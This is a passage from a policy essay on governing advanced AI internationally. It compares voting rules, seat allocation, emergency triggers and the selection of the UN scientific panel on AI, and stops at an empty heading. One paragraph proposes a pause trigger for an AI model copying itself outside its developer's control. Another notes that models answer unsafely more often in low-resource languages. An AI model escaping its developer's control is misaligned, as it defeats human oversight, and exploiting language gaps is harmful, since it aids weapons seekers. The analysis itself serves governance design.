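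1. Some of these countries could host the computers that train dangerous models, so their domestic laws would matter. India, for example, had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, four of which ranked among the world's 500 most powerful. This claim still holds in a weaker form. The American and Chinese shares leave only about a tenth of the largest AI machines' power for everyone else. Still, a US rule of November 2026 requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using data centres there (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). Washington would hardly bother if those data centres were unimportant. But the rule also shows that a host country's influence depends on chips that another government can withhold.

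2. Developers rely on people in these countries to rate the answers of AI models, and then train the models to give the answers that raters prefer. A government could attach safety conditions to this work. This is now the weakest claim, because developers get more of their training signal from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, and from ratings by other AI models. Even in 2023 a company could have moved the work to another country.

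3. Companies publish powerful models that anyone can download and retrain, and somebody in a Global South country could turn one into something dangerous. This still holds, and it may matter more than the other two technical claims, because retraining an existing model takes far less computing power than building one. It gives these governments a responsibility more than a bargaining chip, though. Few of them would want to threaten to leave dangerous developers alone.

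4. Global South countries have helped to shape earlier international rules, partly through the arguments they chose to make. On patents, for instance, they argued that public health should come first. The claim partly holds for AI. El Salvador's UN ambassador co-chaired the first UN AI Dialogue, and India hosted a summit, but neither meeting could bind the leading companies.

Abungu and colleagues also ask what would happen if these countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial for their development. There are signs that this is happening. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the UN AI Dialogue, governments ranked help with building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The same diplomatic influence could therefore weaken safety rules.

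Dependence limits what these countries can demand, because a government that worries about losing access to a product is in a weak position to insist on rules for it. In June 2026, India said Washington had promised it continued access to American AI, after restrictions on Anthropic's models had raised doubts (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch'*).

### Matching breadth to the problem

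Which case is stronger depends on how individual countries' efforts combine. The economist Scott Barrett sets out the possibilities in *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

| What the result depends on | Example | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| The weakest participant | Eradicating smallpox | Every country where the virus survives |
| The sum of efforts | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | The largest emitters above all |
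| One best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | One capable country or group |

Smallpox could have spread again from any country that failed to eliminate it, so eradication required every country to succeed. Emissions add up wherever they come from, so a large cut in one country can make up for inaction in another. One successful mission would be enough to deflect an asteroid, and a second-best attempt might add nothing.

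The testing rule described earlier differs between the first two cases. The small group's rule requires nine months of testing for 90 per cent of AI development and none for the rest, while the wider rule requires one month for all of it.

- If harm builds up gradually, as with ordinary online fraud, the average matters. The small group achieves 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 months, against 1 month for the wider group.
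- If one untested model could kill everyone, the minimum matters. The small group achieves 0 months and the wider group 1.

One month may be too short to find much, so a wide agreement is not necessarily safe. The three countries would do better to offer the fourth something in exchange for accepting nine months, perhaps money, chips or access to their models. To find out what it would accept, they need to bring it into the negotiations.

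Different decisions about AI therefore need different groups. Controlling the spread of tools for designing biological weapons depends on the weakest participant. Finding a reliable way to control advanced AI depends more on the best single effort, since one laboratory could find it and publish it. Everyone building such systems would then have to use the method, so success would again depend on the weakest participant.

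The table covers who has to do the work, not who should have a say. One country could deflect an asteroid without help, but the countries along its possible path should still have a say in approving the mission.

### The nuclear ban treaty

In July 2017, at a UN conference, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It forbids its members to develop, possess, use or threaten to use these weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the negotiations, and none has joined. The treaty entered into force in January 2021, and more than 70 states had joined it by late 2025.

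The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has many members but has changed little in what they do, because nearly all of them had already given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It has not eliminated any warheads. Supporters answer that it aims to make nuclear weapons shameful even for countries that haven't joined, and that it commits members to help victims of nuclear use and testing. That help is worth having, but any effect on the nuclear powers would be slow and hard to detect.

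The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today, mostly because of treaties between Washington and Moscow and cuts that each made alone. For large reductions, the evidence clearly favours negotiating with the few states that have the weapons.

The nuclear record is less favourable on reliability. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and the rest of the world could do nothing to extend it. In November the leaders of the United States, China and Russia promised a dialogue on nuclear risk, but EconoTimes noted that their declaration contained no new arms control agreement. The five recognised nuclear powers had also promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Frustration with their slow progress was a main reason other states wrote the treaty banning nuclear weapons.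 This record suggests that a small group can get other countries to accept restraint for a long time, but that they may lose patience if the group doesn't keep its own promises.

### The AI summits

In November 2023 Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", as Natorski (2025) notes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, credit the first two summits with safety commitments from leading companies, an international scientific report, and national institutes to test AI systems.

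The later summits covered more subjects. The Paris summit in February 2025 added topics such as the future of work and culture, and its title replaced "safety" with "action". According to Chesterman, many attendees described it as closer to a trade show than a forum for managing AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was about "impact" and offered 700 sessions. More than 80 countries signed its declaration at first, and support eventually reached 91 parties, including the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia, according to Sina's *《AI影响峰会宣言》签署* (2026, in Chinese).

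Support for the declarations roughly tripled while attention moved away from catastrophic risk. Broader participation may have contributed to this shift, which looks like the dilution that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom predicted. But the signatories at Bletchley Park already included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, so a fairly diverse group had managed to agree on safety. Each host also chose its own agenda, and the most powerful participant, the United States, was pushing in the same direction. By the time of the Paris summit it had a new government that opposed safety rules, and in New Delhi Kratsios praised the change of name.

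Velasco and colleagues proposed a compromise shortly before the Paris summit. In a core track, major AI companies and countries with significant AI capabilities would deal with the most advanced systems. A second track would let a wider range of countries discuss how AI could serve the public. The next summit, in Geneva in 2027, would be an opportunity to try this.

The core track might well restore the summits' focus. But as drafted, the plan would have the excluded countries discuss the benefits of AI while the core group dealt with the systems that might kill their people, chose the hosts and ran the committee that helps decide whom to invite. A better version would let the core group draft a safety rule, but require it to publish the draft and answer objections from every country before adopting it.

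### Deciding in an emergency

Consulting 193 governments takes time, and some dangers grow quickly. If cases of a disease double every three days, they increase about fivefold in a week.

The World Health Organization's director-general can break a deadlock by declaring an international health emergency without a vote by member states, after hearing from a committee of outside experts. The committee was divided over the new coronavirus on 22 and 23 January 2020, and the declaration came on 30 January. In July 2022 the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over mpox although nine committee members were against it and six were in favour.

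Governments accept the director-general's wide discretion partly because its consequences are limited. His recommendations expire after three months unless he renews them, and governments may ignore them. Amendments in force since September 2025 added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", but the United States rejected them and left the organisation in January 2026.

Agreeing on a trigger in advance also saves time. Under the asteroid guidelines, observers issue a warning when an object more than about 10 metres across has over a 1 per cent chance of hitting Earth. SMPAG, the space agencies' advisory group, should start planning missions if the object is larger than about 50 metres and could hit within 50 years. When the asteroid 2024 YR4 passed the warning threshold, nobody had to negotiate over whether the danger was serious. But the thresholds only trigger warnings and planning,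 and governments have not agreed on who could order a launch.

In 2023 Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked member states for standing authority to convene an "emergency platform" after any sufficiently severe global shock. A trigger this vague gives a lot of power to whoever interprets it. The platform would have brought governments, UN agencies, development banks and companies together for a limited period. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, member states did not grant this authority. They asked him only to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response within its existing powers. Chesterman observes that major changes in international institutions usually follow a crisis, and creating the platform may require one too.

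The United States and China have started with a bilateral plan. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents. Before the summit, officials had discussed using it for incidents serious enough to affect national security (The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*). But An ninh Thủ đô's *Mỹ - Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* (in Vietnamese) reports that neither side explained what would count as an incident, how the channel would work or which agencies would use it.

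Progress since then has been modest. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the US and China would be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents, and that they expected to share methods for testing models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* (in Portuguese) reported that the details were still unsettled when Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

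A warning channel between Washington and Beijing could be quick, because only two governments have to agree on how to use it, but either can close it. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after a senior American politician visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to reopen it, but they rarely used it afterwards (UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*). Other countries might not be warned at all, because neither government has promised to tell anyone else about a dangerous AI system, whereas every UN member state heard about the asteroid 2024 YR4. Requiring the two governments to pass on warnings within a day would barely slow them down, though they might share less with each other if they knew that everyone would hear it.

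A body with real powers could combine these methods. Suppose that after an agreed trigger, such as an AI model copying itself outside its developer's control, 15 states could order a company to pause the model for 30 days. The order would lapse unless two-thirds of all member states voted to extend it. The small group could act at once but could not prolong the pause on its own.

Later approval works only for steps that governments can reverse. A company can restart a paused AI model, but nobody can undo a failed attempt to deflect an asteroid. Expiry dates can also be dangerous. If a few states were cooling the planet with sulphur and stopped when their mandate ran out, temperatures would rise quickly. The wider membership needs to decide on such a programme before it begins, even if the delay does harm.

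## Dividing seats and votes

Before a council of 15 states could pause an AI model, governments would have to agree on which states sit on it and how much each vote counts. Governments have tried several ways of dividing seats and votes in other bodies. Comparing them requires some arithmetic, because a state's share of the votes can differ greatly from its influence on the result.

### Measuring voting power

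Suppose a body has three members with 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 votes (the quota) to pass. The third member looks unimportant. One can check this by listing every group of members that could pass a proposal and finding which members of each group are decisive, meaning that the proposal would fail if they alone changed sides.

| Members in favour | Total votes | Decisive members |
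|---|---|---|
| 50 and 49 | 99 | Both |
| 50 and 1 | 51 | Both |
| All three | 100 | Only the member with 50 |

The members with 49 and 1 votes are one vote short of passing anything together. The largest member is therefore decisive three times and the others once each. The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf published in 1965, divides the number of times each member is decisive by the total for all members. The largest member has 60 per cent of the voting power and the other two have 20 per cent each, so the member with 1 vote has as much power as the member with 49.

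Luxembourg had the opposite problem in the early European Economic Community, where it was formally included but had no voting power. France, West Germany and Italy had 4 votes each in the Council, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 votes to pass. Since every other country had an even number of votes, the others could never reach exactly 11, so Luxembourg's vote could never change the result.

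The index treats all combinations of yes and no votes as equally likely, as if each government tossed a coin. Governments have allies and rivals, so the index is poor at predicting a particular vote. It is more useful for designing a body that should last for decades, because the designer cannot know what the alliances will be.

### One state, one vote

In the UN General Assembly every member state has one vote, and important questions need two-thirds of those voting. This gives citizens of small states more voting power per person than citizens of large ones. If all 193 members vote, the 129 least populous can pass a resolution, although they contain less than a tenth of the world's people, and the 65 least populous, with about 1 per cent, can block one. Most Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, so this imbalance matters less than it otherwise would.

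Votes in proportion to population might seem the obvious correction. In 1946 Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, argued that this would give large countries too much. Suppose each government holds a referendum and votes as the majority of its N voters wish. One person's vote changes the national result only if the other voters split evenly. If there are 2m other voters and each tosses a coin, the probability of an even split is

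(2m)! ÷ (m! × m! × 2²ᵐ) ≈ 1/√(πm),

using Stirling's approximation for factorials. In a large country m is about N/2, so the probability is about

√(2/(πN)).

With 101 voters, each voter's chance of being decisive is about 8 per cent. If the electorate quadruples, that chance only halves.

A person's influence on the international decision is the chance that their vote decides their country's position, multiplied by the chance that the country's vote decides the outcome. The first chance is inversely proportional to the square root of the country's population, so to give people everywhere equal influence, the second must be proportional to that square root. India has about 140,000 times as many people as Tuvalu, so under Penrose's rule it should have about 374 times the voting power (√140,000).

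Poland proposed square-root voting for the European Union in 2007, when it stood to lose influence under the alternative. The other members rejected the proposal. Most Union decisions now require the support of 55 per cent of member states, representing 65 per cent of the population.

The rule depends heavily on the coin-tossing assumption, but voters in a country watch the same news and often swing together. If a country's level of support is instead equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, the number of yes votes among the other N − 1 people can take N equally likely values, only one of which is an even split. A voter's chance of being decisive falls to 1/N, so equal influence would require voting power in proportion to population, and India would need 140,000 times as much as Tuvalu.

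Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi tested the two patterns on American and European elections in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004), and the data fitted 1/N much better. This weakens Penrose's argument considerably. One could still defend a square root as a compromise between equal states and equal persons, but negotiators could just as reasonably choose another compromise.

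### Permanent seats and vetoes

If no member abstains, a Security Council resolution passes when all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members vote for it. There are 848 combinations of members that can pass a resolution, and each permanent member is decisive in all of them. An elected member is decisive only when exactly three of the other nine elected members vote yes, which happens in 84 combinations. By this measure, a permanent member has about ten times the voting power of an elected one, with 16.7 per cent of the total against 1.7 per cent.

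Any seven of the elected members can block a resolution by withholding their votes. They rarely do, probably because they come from different regions and leave after two years.

The five permanent members can also block any change to the formula, because an amendment to the UN Charter needs ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five. The Council has grown only once, in 1965, when it gained four elected seats. If a new body grants vetoes, they will probably be hard to remove later.

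### Votes for money

The International Monetary Fund lends to countries in financial trouble and gives more votes to members that pay in more. A fund for pandemic vaccines or AI safety research might well use the same voting rule.

The IMF shares 5.502 per cent of all votes equally among its members as "basic votes". Each member gets one more vote for every 100,000 units of its quota, or financial subscription. Ethiopia's quota is 300.7 million units, which gives it 3,007 votes. Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* puts its total at 4,459, which implies that about a third are basic votes. Even so, Ethiopia has 0.09 per cent of the voting power for a population of more than 130 million.

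The United States has roughly 16 per cent of the votes in the IMF. Major decisions need 85 per cent, so it can block them alone, as GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* points out. China, India, Russia and Brazil have nearly 40 per cent of the world's people but only about 13.5 per cent of the votes between them, which is too few to block a major decision.

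The US veto at the IMF has slowed attempts to change members' voting shares. In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to give more weight to countries such as China, Brazil and Mexico. Key parts of the package needed acceptance from three-fifths of members, together holding 85 per cent of the votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014). They took effect in January 2016, after the US Congress approved them.

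The next increase, which the governors approved in December 2023, raises every quota by 50 per cent, so it hardly changes relative power. In October 2026 the US administration was still seeking Congress's approval for it and wanted a new formula for later changes (IANS, *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*, 2026).

Members will find it hard to agree on a new formula because they disagree about how to measure an economy. Emerging and developing countries have about 40 per cent of the votes. They produce about 60 per cent of world output when adjusted for lower local prices, but only a little over 40 per cent at market exchange rates. In principles the IMF (2026) published in April, members promised that quota shares would better reflect the world economy, but also that no member's share would change too much in one review. A fast-growing country's quota share may therefore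 lag behind its share of the world economy for decades.

Large contributors can also influence decisions that never reach a vote. GZERO Media reports that the IMF reduced its work on climate and gender under US pressure, and that other members reportedly felt pressure to avoid discussing climate. The US treasury secretary had complained of "mission creep", and one can reasonably think a lender should focus on financial stability. The veto explains only part of this influence. The United States had withdrawn from 66 other international bodies, so the IMF had good reason to fear losing its largest shareholder.

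### Seats for the technically advanced

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. Its Board of Governors can report a country to the Security Council. Under Article VI of the IAEA's statute, the 35 members of the Board get their seats in two ways:

- The outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced" in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member in any of eight world regions that the ten leave out. In practice this produces 13 seats.
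- The General Conference, where every member state has a vote, elects 22 more for two-year terms. Latin America gets five of these, Africa and Western Europe four each, and the other regions fewer.

Each state on the Board has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority. The designated states cannot outvote the elected ones, but they have the privilege of staying on the Board. About 155 other states are eligible for the 22 elected seats, so if they took equal turns, each would serve two years in every 14.

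Developing countries objected to this early on. During the negotiations in 1956, India's delegate warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it (Mayhew, 2026, *A Long and Tiresome Journey*). India then received a designated seat as the most advanced country in South Asia. The regional part of the formula gave a developing country lasting influence that a ranking by technology alone would have denied it.

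The other regions could not rely on informal promises. Three of the original elected seats belonged to no region, and an unwritten agreement promised one of them to Africa and the Middle East. The region's candidate lost in the first election, in 1957. Members later wrote the number of seats for each region into the statute.

Iran has complained since 2015 that the Board has a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership". Iran has an obvious motive, because the Board has repeatedly criticised its nuclear programme, but the description is fairly accurate. The sitting Board decides which states count as most advanced, and most of the states it designates already sit on it, so they are judging themselves.

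Changing the Board has proved even harder than changing the IMF. In 1999 the General Conference approved an expansion to 43 seats, which needs acceptance by two-thirds of all member states. By 2025 only 68 of the necessary 120 had accepted. Mayhew's figures show that the gap is widening. Acceptances rose by one a year between 2017 and 2025, while new states joining the agency raised the number required by an average of 1.3 a year from 2007 to 2025. Fixing the required number on the day of the vote would have prevented that rise.

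The expansion also requires a list, approved by 90 per cent of those voting, that places every member in a region. No such list exists, partly because Arab states refused to share a region with Israel before a peace settlement. A state that no regional group admits cannot stand for election. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, tried for about three decades before the Far East group admitted it after the 2025 conference. Twelve states still have no region. A new body can avoid these problems by assigning every state to a region in its founding treaty and barring groups from refusing members.

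### Double majorities

A double majority requires a proposal to win two separate counts. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, adopted this rule in 1994. It had previously used the World Bank's system, which gives more votes to members that contribute more money. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 June 2025* (2025) attributes the change to developing countries' demands for democratic decisions.

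Under the GEF Council's rules (GEF, 2024), 16 of its 32 seats go to developing countries, 14 to developed countries and 2 to central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. If the Council can't reach consensus, any member may demand a formal vote. A decision then needs the support of 60 per cent of all participating states, and of countries that together gave 60 per cent of all contributions. Contributions are counted from the beginning, so a country that gave generously in the 1990s keeps that voting weight even if it has stopped paying.

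To see what the second count does, imagine a body of ten states. Two rich ones contribute 40 per cent of the money each, and eight poor ones contribute 2.5 per cent each. A proposal needs six states and 60 per cent of the contributions. Several groups can block it:

- Both rich states can, because the others have only 20 per cent of the money.
- Any five poor states can, because only five states remain.
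- One rich state and one poor state can, because the others have 40 + 17.5 = 57.5 per cent.

A single rich state cannot block a proposal, since the others have exactly 60 per cent. The next table uses the Banzhaf index to compare this rule with three alternatives for the same ten states. The last column shows how many of the 1,024 possible combinations of yes and no votes would pass a proposal.

| Rule | Power of each rich state | Power of each poor state | Combinations that pass |
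|---|---|---|---|
| Six of the ten states | 10% | 10% | 386 |
| 60% of contributions | 48.5% | 0.4% | 258 |
| Both of these | 26.2% | 5.9% | 165 |
| Consensus | 10% | 10% | 1 |

When voting weight depends only on financial contributions, the poor states pay 20 per cent of the budget and have about 3 per cent of the voting power. Under the double majority they have nearly half of the voting power, but fewer proposals pass.

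In the example, a rich state that wants to stop a measure needs only one poor ally, which it may be able to win over with aid or a trade deal. Lowering the contributions threshold from 60 to 55 per cent would raise the number of allies it needs to three. Before fixing a threshold, designers should use the real figures to check how many allies such a state would need.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, counts countries' votes in two groups instead of weighting them by money. The parties can tighten the limits on a chemical already covered if two-thirds of those voting agree, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. About three-quarters of the parties are developing countries, so they could pass a change on their own if a majority of the others weren't also required. The new limits bind every party,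 including those that voted against them.

In practice both bodies decide by consensus. *Global Environment Facility Fund (GEF)*, by the GEF's evaluation office (GEF IEO), describes all Council decisions this way. The voting rule probably still affects the bargaining, because a lone objector knows that the others could outvote it.

A body for advanced AI could use the Montreal method, requiring separate majorities among the states that host leading developers and among the rest. But if the first group contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. Adding countries that supply essential equipment, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, would reduce this problem, but the United States and China might then refuse to join.

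### Consensus

A consensus rule gives every member a veto, which makes them formally equal. In practice, it favours states that are content with the status quo, since they get what they want if the talks fail. Negotiations on the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 are an example.

In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol to make up for its lack of inspectors through declarations of relevant laboratories and visits to them. By July 2001 the chairman had produced a 218-page compromise. Pearson, Dando and Sims, in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, report that more than 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part supported it as the basis for a final decision. On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, said the United States could not accept the text "even with changes".

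His full statement appears in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001). He argued that almost any sizeable biological laboratory can make weapons, and that the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. Countries would declare only some of their sites, and inspectors would visit only some of those. If countries declared a tenth of their sites and inspectors visited a tenth of those, for example, inspectors would see 1 per cent of the total. He thought such visits had almost no chance of catching a cheat but could expose commercial secrets and America's defences against biological attack.

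The argument about laboratories is serious, and it would also apply to many proposals for inspecting small AI projects. The concern for commercial secrets is more ambiguous, since it may have been legitimate or may have put the biotechnology industry's interests ahead of everyone's safety. The other governments had no way to tell which, because a state that uses a veto does not have to persuade anybody.

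The other delegations could have drawn up a treaty without the United States, but most were unwilling to continue. They could not agree on a report of the session because they disagreed over whether to blame Washington (Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating process, and the members suspended their review conference on its last day (Brugger, in *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*).

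In 2022 the members set up a new working group, which also decides by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of the August session delegations had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the group's draft report. That figure overstates how close they are to consensus, because on the first day of the session some delegations refused to confirm paragraphs they had already accepted in informal talks. Even the formally agreed paragraphs commit nobody unless the whole report passes.

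Most delegations broadly supported the draft, but Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. Only the United States opposed a compromise on the geographical balance of scientific experts. Members also disagreed about transfer controls, which let countries refuse to export biological materials and equipment. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), some states prioritize access for peaceful uses, while others prioritize their right to refuse exports. The chairman set aside the question of whether the new bodies in the draft should themselves work by consensus, because it was too divisive.

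The group's last session will run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, and a review conference will consider any report in 2027. The current draft is less ambitious than the 2001 text, which would have created inspections. It would create advisory and assistance bodies and another group to discuss verification.

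A majority can sometimes get around a veto by taking a decision to another forum. In 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, so each of them can still block it, and several, including India and the United States, haven't ratified it.

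### Which capture each rule invites

Each of these rules guards against a real danger, and each is open to a different kind of capture.

| Rule | What it protects against | Capture it invites |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | A few rich or populous states dominating the rest | By a bloc of small governments, or by someone who buys their votes |
| Permanent seats with vetoes | Decisions that a great power would resist by force | By any permanent member protecting itself or an ally |
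| Votes for money | Members spending other people's money carelessly | By the largest contributors |
| Seats for the most advanced | Decisions by people who don't understand the technology | By the industry under inspection, through its home governments |
| Double majority | One group of countries outvoting another | By a large contributor that can win over a few allies and block |
| Consensus | Obligations that a state never accepted | By any interest that controls one government |

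The rules in the top half of the table (except the veto) mostly let a narrow group push decisions through. Vetoes, double majorities and consensus make that difficult, but they let a narrow group block decisions. If a body must impose safeguards, narrow interests are more likely to capture it by blocking, because an industry that dislikes a safeguard only has to stop it. Consensus is a poor choice for such a body, even though states accept it most easily. A double majority, with an attempt at consensus first, seems the better compromise if nobody can block a decision with only one or two allies.

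Much also depends on what happens when no proposal passes. If a pause on an AI model lapses unless two-thirds of all 193 states vote to extend it, the developer can end the pause by getting 65 governments to vote no or stay away. If the pause continues until two-thirds vote to lift it, a competitor can keep the model off the market by getting 65 governments to do the same. Requiring only a simple majority of all states would raise the number to 97 in both cases. For a model that has already escaped its developer's control, it is safer for the pause to continue by default, because governments can later lift a mistaken pause but may not be able to undo a mistaken release.

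## Choosing scientific experts from every region

Before governments vote on whether to pause an AI model, they need to know how dangerous it is. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), or UN AI Panel, notes that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Their governments depend on outside experts, so whoever chooses the experts influences what those governments will believe.

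This is true even of experts who only advise, because they decide which dangers governments hear about. For example, AI models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little text online than in English. Someone who wanted help with a biological weapon could exploit this, but researchers who tested models only in English would miss it. The UN AI Panel includes people who develop language technology for Africa and Southeast Asia, which may be one reason its report mentions the weakness.

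Experts also decide what counts as evidence, and two defensible standards can lead to very different reports. Nobody has observed a human extinction, so a panel that accepts only observed harms will write about fake videos and job losses, while one that also extrapolates from laboratory tests will write about losing control of AI.

### How the UN chose its AI Panel

The General Assembly created the Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, which means that they don't represent their governments. They summarise existing research every year without recommending policies, and they may not cover military uses of AI. The selection had five steps:

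1. Anyone could apply between 25 September and 31 October 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* puts the number of applications at over 2,600, from more than 140 countries, so about one applicant in 65 succeeded. Governments could also nominate people, and the secretary-general had to give their nominations "due consideration".
2. Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. The resolution neither excludes people with such interests nor requires the UN to publish the disclosures.
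3. Three parts of the UN system reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office, according to Inquirer, a Philippine news outlet.
4. Guterres, the secretary-general, recommended 40 people on 4 February 2026 (IISD lists their countries). He had to balance regions and sexes, and could pick no more than two people with the same nationality or the same affiliation.
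5. The General Assembly approved the list later that month by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions.

The United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States mainly objected to any UN role in AI, but its delegate also complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. That complaint has some merit, because the resolution required published criteria but not an explanation of why one candidate was chosen over another.

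Another 72 states cast no vote. Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, an essay by a former employee of the International Atomic Energy Agency, interprets the absences as quiet dissatisfaction, because small island states and smaller African countries were absent most often. But those countries have the smallest diplomatic missions, so their delegates may have been in other meetings.

Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of Russia's nominee, Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank who also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, Ukraine's delegate said the nominee had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and might therefore have a conflict of interest.

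The concern is reasonable because Sberbank is state-owned and develops AI models, although Ukraine is at war with Russia and would probably have objected to almost any Russian nominee. The Panel's preliminary report mentions one of Sberbank's models, GigaChat, but only in a list of models from various countries. The same concern applies to the members who work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce.

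The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject Neznamov without rejecting the other 39. Separate votes would have let states remove experts with serious conflicts of interest, but also experts whose findings they feared.

### Where the members come from

The essay in Envoy claims that more than two-thirds of the panel's members come from the Global North or hold a second nationality there, but it gives no count. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* has a short biography of each member, so readers can check the claim. The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. The table sorts them by the UN's regional groups. The "others" in the last group include the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye.

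| Regional group | Members | Share of the Panel | Share of UN member states | Approximate share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 28% | 19% |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 25% | 28% | 57% |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 7.5% | 12% | 4% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 17% | 8% |
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 37.5% | 15% | 12% |

The Western group's share of members is about three times its share of the world's population. Africa's share of members roughly matches its share of the population but is lower than its share of states. Asia is the furthest below its population share, partly because India and China can have at most two members each.

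Testing the claim in Envoy requires a definition of the North. The next table counts Europe (including Russia), North America, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye as North, and everywhere else as South.

| Measure | North | South | Both, or not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality on the official list | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Place of work | 24 | 9 | 7 |

By listed nationality, 20 of the Panel's members are Northern and 20 are Southern. For the claim to be true, at least 27 members would need a Northern nationality, so at least seven of the Southern members would need one as well as their listed nationality. The official list gives only one nationality per person. Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist who co-chairs the Panel with Yoshua Bengio, is also an American citizen. IDRC's *AI for Development research partners appointed to the UN's new expert panel* describes Rita Orji,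 whom the UN lists under Nigeria, as Canadian. Counting these two, 22 members have a Northern nationality, and the biographies don't show whether another five do.

The criticism is much better supported when members are counted by where they work. Two members work in both North and South, and the biographies of five give no location. Of the other 33 members, 24 (73 per cent) work in the North. The share is still 69 per cent if the two who work in both are counted as Southern.

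The difference is clearest for Africa. Of the eight members listed under African countries, only three work solely in Africa, and one of those runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. A fourth, Tegawendé Bissyandé, works in both Burkina Faso and Luxembourg. Three others are at universities in the United States, Canada and Switzerland, and the last runs a company whose location the UN doesn't give.

The limit of two members per nationality has a similar gap, because it does not restrict how many members work in one country. The Panel has two Americans, but at least seven members work in the United States.

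Of the 40 members, 26 work mainly for universities, seven for companies, three for public research bodies or programmes, one for a health charity and one for a news organisation. The biographies of the other two name no employer. The four members who work for large American technology companies are listed under Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy, so the nationality limit did not restrict that industry's presence. The limit on affiliations didn't either, because it applies to each company separately.

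Whether place of work matters more than nationality depends on what a regional expert is needed for. A Senegalese scientist at Princeton may understand Senegal's needs very well, and an Iranian at an American university may be safer contradicting Iran's government than a colleague in Tehran. But the essay in Envoy is right that appointing scientists who have emigrated does little for the institutions they left behind. When the Panel publishes a warning, the government in Dakar may still have nobody nearby who can explain it.

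### What the Panel has said about catastrophe

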